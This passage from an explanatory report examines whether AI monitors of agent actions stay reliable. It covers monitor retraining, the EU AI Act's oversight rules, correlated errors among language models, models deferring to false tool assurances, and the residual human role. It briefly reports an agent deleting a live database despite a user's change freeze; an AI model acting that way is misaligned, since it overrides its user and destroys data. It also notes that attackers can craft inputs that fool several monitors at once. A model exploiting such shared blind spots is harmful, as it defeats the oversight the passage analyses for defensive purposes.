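An organisation can also keep an early version of the monitor and run it silently beside the current one. The early version hasn't learned from years of reviewers' verdicts, so a case that it flags and the current one passes may reveal a new blind spot. In the recursion with d = 0.5, the monitor produced by the first retraining misses 10% of the problems that the old monitor would have caught. Of 10,000 cases, 100 would contain a problem, and the old monitor would catch 9 that the new one misses. Even if the new monitor passed all 495 of the old monitor's false alarms, one in 56 of the cases flagged only by the old monitor would contain a problem, compared with about one in 630 of all the cases the new monitor left unflagged.

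Auditors can use such disagreements to decide where to look, but not to determine which version is right. The new version may have correctly learned that a command is safe or that a policy has changed. Comparing the versions also can't reveal problems that both miss, so it can supplement random audits but not replace them.

### What European law requires

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

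*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads this as requiring a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. But someone who can override a system may not notice when to do so, and the experiments described earlier show that people can follow an aid they know is fallible. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Article 14 doesn't prescribe audits or planted cases, but their results would be more direct evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

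For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Both people may still defer to the system. If each deferred on half of the cases and otherwise accepted 20% of wrong matches, 36% of wrong matches would pass both checks, compared with 4% if neither deferred.

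Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must also mitigate any such feedback loops that remain. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists self-reinforcing bias from feedback loops and inaccurate data labels among the risks the Act implicitly addresses. A monitor that updates itself after every verdict clearly continues to learn in use. It is less clear whether the rule covers a monitor that engineers retrain and release every few months, although the same errors can circulate in both.

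Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The obligations for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

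## Whether a second AI model can supply the independent check

If reviewers tire and defer to the monitor, an organisation could have a second AI model check the monitor's work instead. The second model would assess each case without seeing the monitor's verdict, and a flag from either model would stop the case.

A model's performance doesn't decline over a long session. In Anthropic's study, the classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands and did as well late in a session as at the start. A model can also check every case cheaply. Ghanem describes the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which AI systems found and repaired software flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 real, previously unknown ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

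A second model adds less the more it misses the same problems as the monitor. Suppose each model misses 10% of problems. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of problems. If the second model misses 60% of the problems the monitor misses, both miss 6%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA:

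CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With two possible answers, these models would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agreed on 91%, CAPA would be 0.5. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

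*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. This measure is weak evidence of how often two models are wrong on the same question. That frequency matters more for a monitor, because a yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way.

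In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with coding agents and counted joint failures directly. They gave the original missile-interceptor specification to agents built on 23 models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Of a million test inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Some programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though different agents had written them in different languages. A common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

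Combining the programs still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and majority votes among three failed 131 times. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program. Without that program, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so running the monitor's own model again with new instructions is unlikely to provide an independent check. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs at the limits of what a program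 must handle.

### Newer models and larger panels

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap heavily. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At these rates, a second model would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors.

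Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this overlap, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong together wherever the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues altered up to a tenth of the key at random and found little change in the correlation among ten judges built on smaller models. But highly accurate judges make few errors, so mistakes in the key could account for a larger share of the errors counted against them.

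Even with a 60% overlap, the second judge would catch 40% of the first one's errors. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, although their misses were much closer to being independent of the classifier's. Choosing between answers is a different task from spotting dangerous commands, but the comparison shows why a capable model can be a better second check than an inattentive person.

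Hossain and colleagues also estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors, the estimate is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the three judges above, ρ was 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, because the two groups shared few errors. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set of cases, about safety, the leading models were less accurate and the mixed panel did best. Adding weaker models can therefore improve a panel's accuracy when the stronger ones make more mistakes, but it doesn't always help, even if the weaker models make different errors.

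*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. The test used 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. However, the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors, about 1.2 times as many as would be expected if their misses were independent. These counts are approximate because software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand.

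Adding more models improves a check only up to a point. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that every model got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong, so no vote among their answers could have got those problems right. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about 2%, so an organisation that compares its models in pairs may underestimate how often they all fail together.

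Majority voting can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A monitoring system could avoid this problem by stopping a case whenever any model objects, but every added model would bring its own false alarms.

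### What two models can share

Buying the second model from a different company removes only some of the reasons for shared errors. The table summarises Ghanem's analysis.

| What the models share | How it can cause shared misses | Effect of changing company |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learn the same idea of what is normal, or the same maliciously planted examples | Small, because companies train on much of the same public material |
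| Base model, or a common model they learned from | Both inherit the same weaknesses | Partial, because models from different companies can have a common ancestor |
| Training method | Both learn similar habits of judging and refusing | Larger, although companies often use the same tests |
| Tools and instructions | One misleading document or faulty setting affects both | None, if the organisation gives both models the same ones |
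| The written requirement | Both approve work that meets a mistaken requirement | None |

Hossain and colleagues' results fit this account. Errors were correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The experiment doesn't show which shared feature caused the correlation.

An attacker can make the overlap worse by searching for inputs that both models get wrong. Ghanem cites research in which inputs designed to deceive one model also deceived other models with a similar structure. A coincident-failure ratio measured on ordinary cases would not reveal this danger.

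Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. A monitor may therefore be too lenient with an agent that makes similar mistakes, even if a different company made the agent.

Retraining the monitor on the second model's verdicts can remove any independence the two models start with. Goel and colleagues found that a model gains more from training on another model's labels when the two make different mistakes. But the monitor may also learn the second model's blind spots, just as it can learn a human reviewer's. An organisation that uses the second model as an independent check should therefore keep that model's verdicts out of the monitor's training data.

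### Models that defer to tools

Models can also lose independence by reading each other's output. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether language models looking for security flaws would defer to a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations on 916 pairs of functions, each pair containing a flawed version and its repaired version.

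Along with the code, the models saw notes in the analyser's format. Some notes were true. Others falsely reported that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing. A model could disprove either kind of false note by reading the function.

False assurances were more harmful than false alarms. One DeepSeek model detected 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. Among seven other models given the same test, false assurances clearly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't clearly reduce accuracy in any model. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

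In its answers, the DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore recognise most false assurances but usually didn't check them. The English second readers of mammograms showed the opposite pattern, copying a colleague's flags but not their passes, so neither pattern holds for every kind of reviewer.

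Better instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% at first, but on new functions detection rose only from 38% to 45%, an increase that could be due to chance. Having the model give a verdict before it saw the notes also did little against false assurances.

A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code and passed any contradictions to the main audit. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, a difference that could be due to chance.

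An explicit false statement is probably more persuasive than the absence of a flag, so these figures don't show how much a second model would defer to a monitor that flagged nothing. They are still a good reason for an organisation to hide the monitor's verdict from the second model, especially when that verdict is "safe".

### Checks that work differently

Some software checks don't rely on a trained model's judgement. They can still fail, but their failures have different causes.

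| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Faults that its rules describe | Actions that are wrong only because the user didn't want them |
| Sanitiser, which watches a program as it runs | Memory errors | Faults in parts of the program that the test didn't run |
| Fuzzer, which feeds a program many unusual inputs | Inputs that make it crash | Quiet leaks of private data |
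| Formal proof | Any departure from a written specification | Mistakes in the specification or in assumptions about the hardware |

A fixed rule could check for unsaved work before "git reset --hard" runs and block the command if it found any. Such a rule isn't affected by fatigue and isn't trained on reviewers' mistakes. But it can't determine whether the user wanted to discard the work, and it would miss a different command with the same effect.

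Organisations can also limit the damage from a dangerous command without having to recognise it. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating development data from live data, improving its recovery system and adding a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

Checks of this kind work best when people can define a fault precisely. Nobody can write an exact rule for whether a shadow on a scan is cancer or a post is harassment, so monitors in those areas rely more on trained judgement. A fixed check should be able to stop a case by itself. If its result only appears as a note to a model, the model may trust a mistaken assurance.

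### Reviewers who use an AI assistant

A reviewer may also ask an AI assistant to help check the monitor. The assistant can make the same errors as the monitor, which the reviewer was supposed to catch, even though the process still looks like human review.

Suppose the monitor and the reviewer's AI assistant each miss 10% of problems, and the assistant misses 60% of the problems the monitor misses. The reviewer misses 20% unaided, independently of both. A problem escapes only if both the monitor and the reviewer miss it, so 2% of problems escape without the assistant. If the reviewer adopts the assistant's verdict on 90% of cases, 5.6% escape, even though the reviewer's miss rate falls from 20% to 11%.

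The assistant would help a reviewer who was much worse at the task. Someone who caught only 5% of the monitor's misses unaided would let 9.5% of all problems escape. Using the assistant in the same way would reduce that to about 6.4%.

Reviewers may not notice that they have become less independent. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

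### What people still have to do

Ghanem argues that people don't have to approve individual actions in general, but that three tasks remain theirs:

- **Deciding what the system should do.** Every automated check compares an action with some requirement, and none can settle whether the requirement is right.
- **Answering for the system.** Current rules hold people and organisations responsible, not software. Ghanem acknowledges that this argument depends on the law as it stands.
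- **Being able to stop it.** An attacker who has corrupted data that all the models learned from may have compromised every model-based check, so the power to halt the system has to come from outside them. A simple automatic device could trigger the halt, but a person has to decide when to trust it.

The more serious an action's consequences and the harder it is to reverse, the more human involvement it needs. For example, an accountable person could authorise software in advance to slow down a burst of suspicious login attempts, because the software must act before anyone would have time to approve it.

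The case for human-AI complementarity gives people a larger role because they may catch errors that models share. Ghanem accepts that people's errors probably overlap less with a model's than another model's errors do. For example, images altered to deceive classifiers influence people only under severe time limits, and even then far less than they influence classifiers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but on different questions, so the comparison is rough.

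People who make different errors from the AI are useful only if they also catch enough problems. The German radiologists described earlier found 13 cancers that the AI missed, so removing the radiologists would have seriously harmed patients. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, added almost nothing to what the classifier caught. Ghanem's short list therefore suits routine permission prompts better than cancer screening.

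The list is also harder to keep short when people can't state their requirements in advance. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" may not consider whether that includes overwriting the project's history until the agent proposes the command. Deciding what the system should do then means deciding about that one action.

Someone also has to check whether the second model is independent of the monitor. A third model with the same blind spot can't do this, so the organisation still needs human audits and planted cases.
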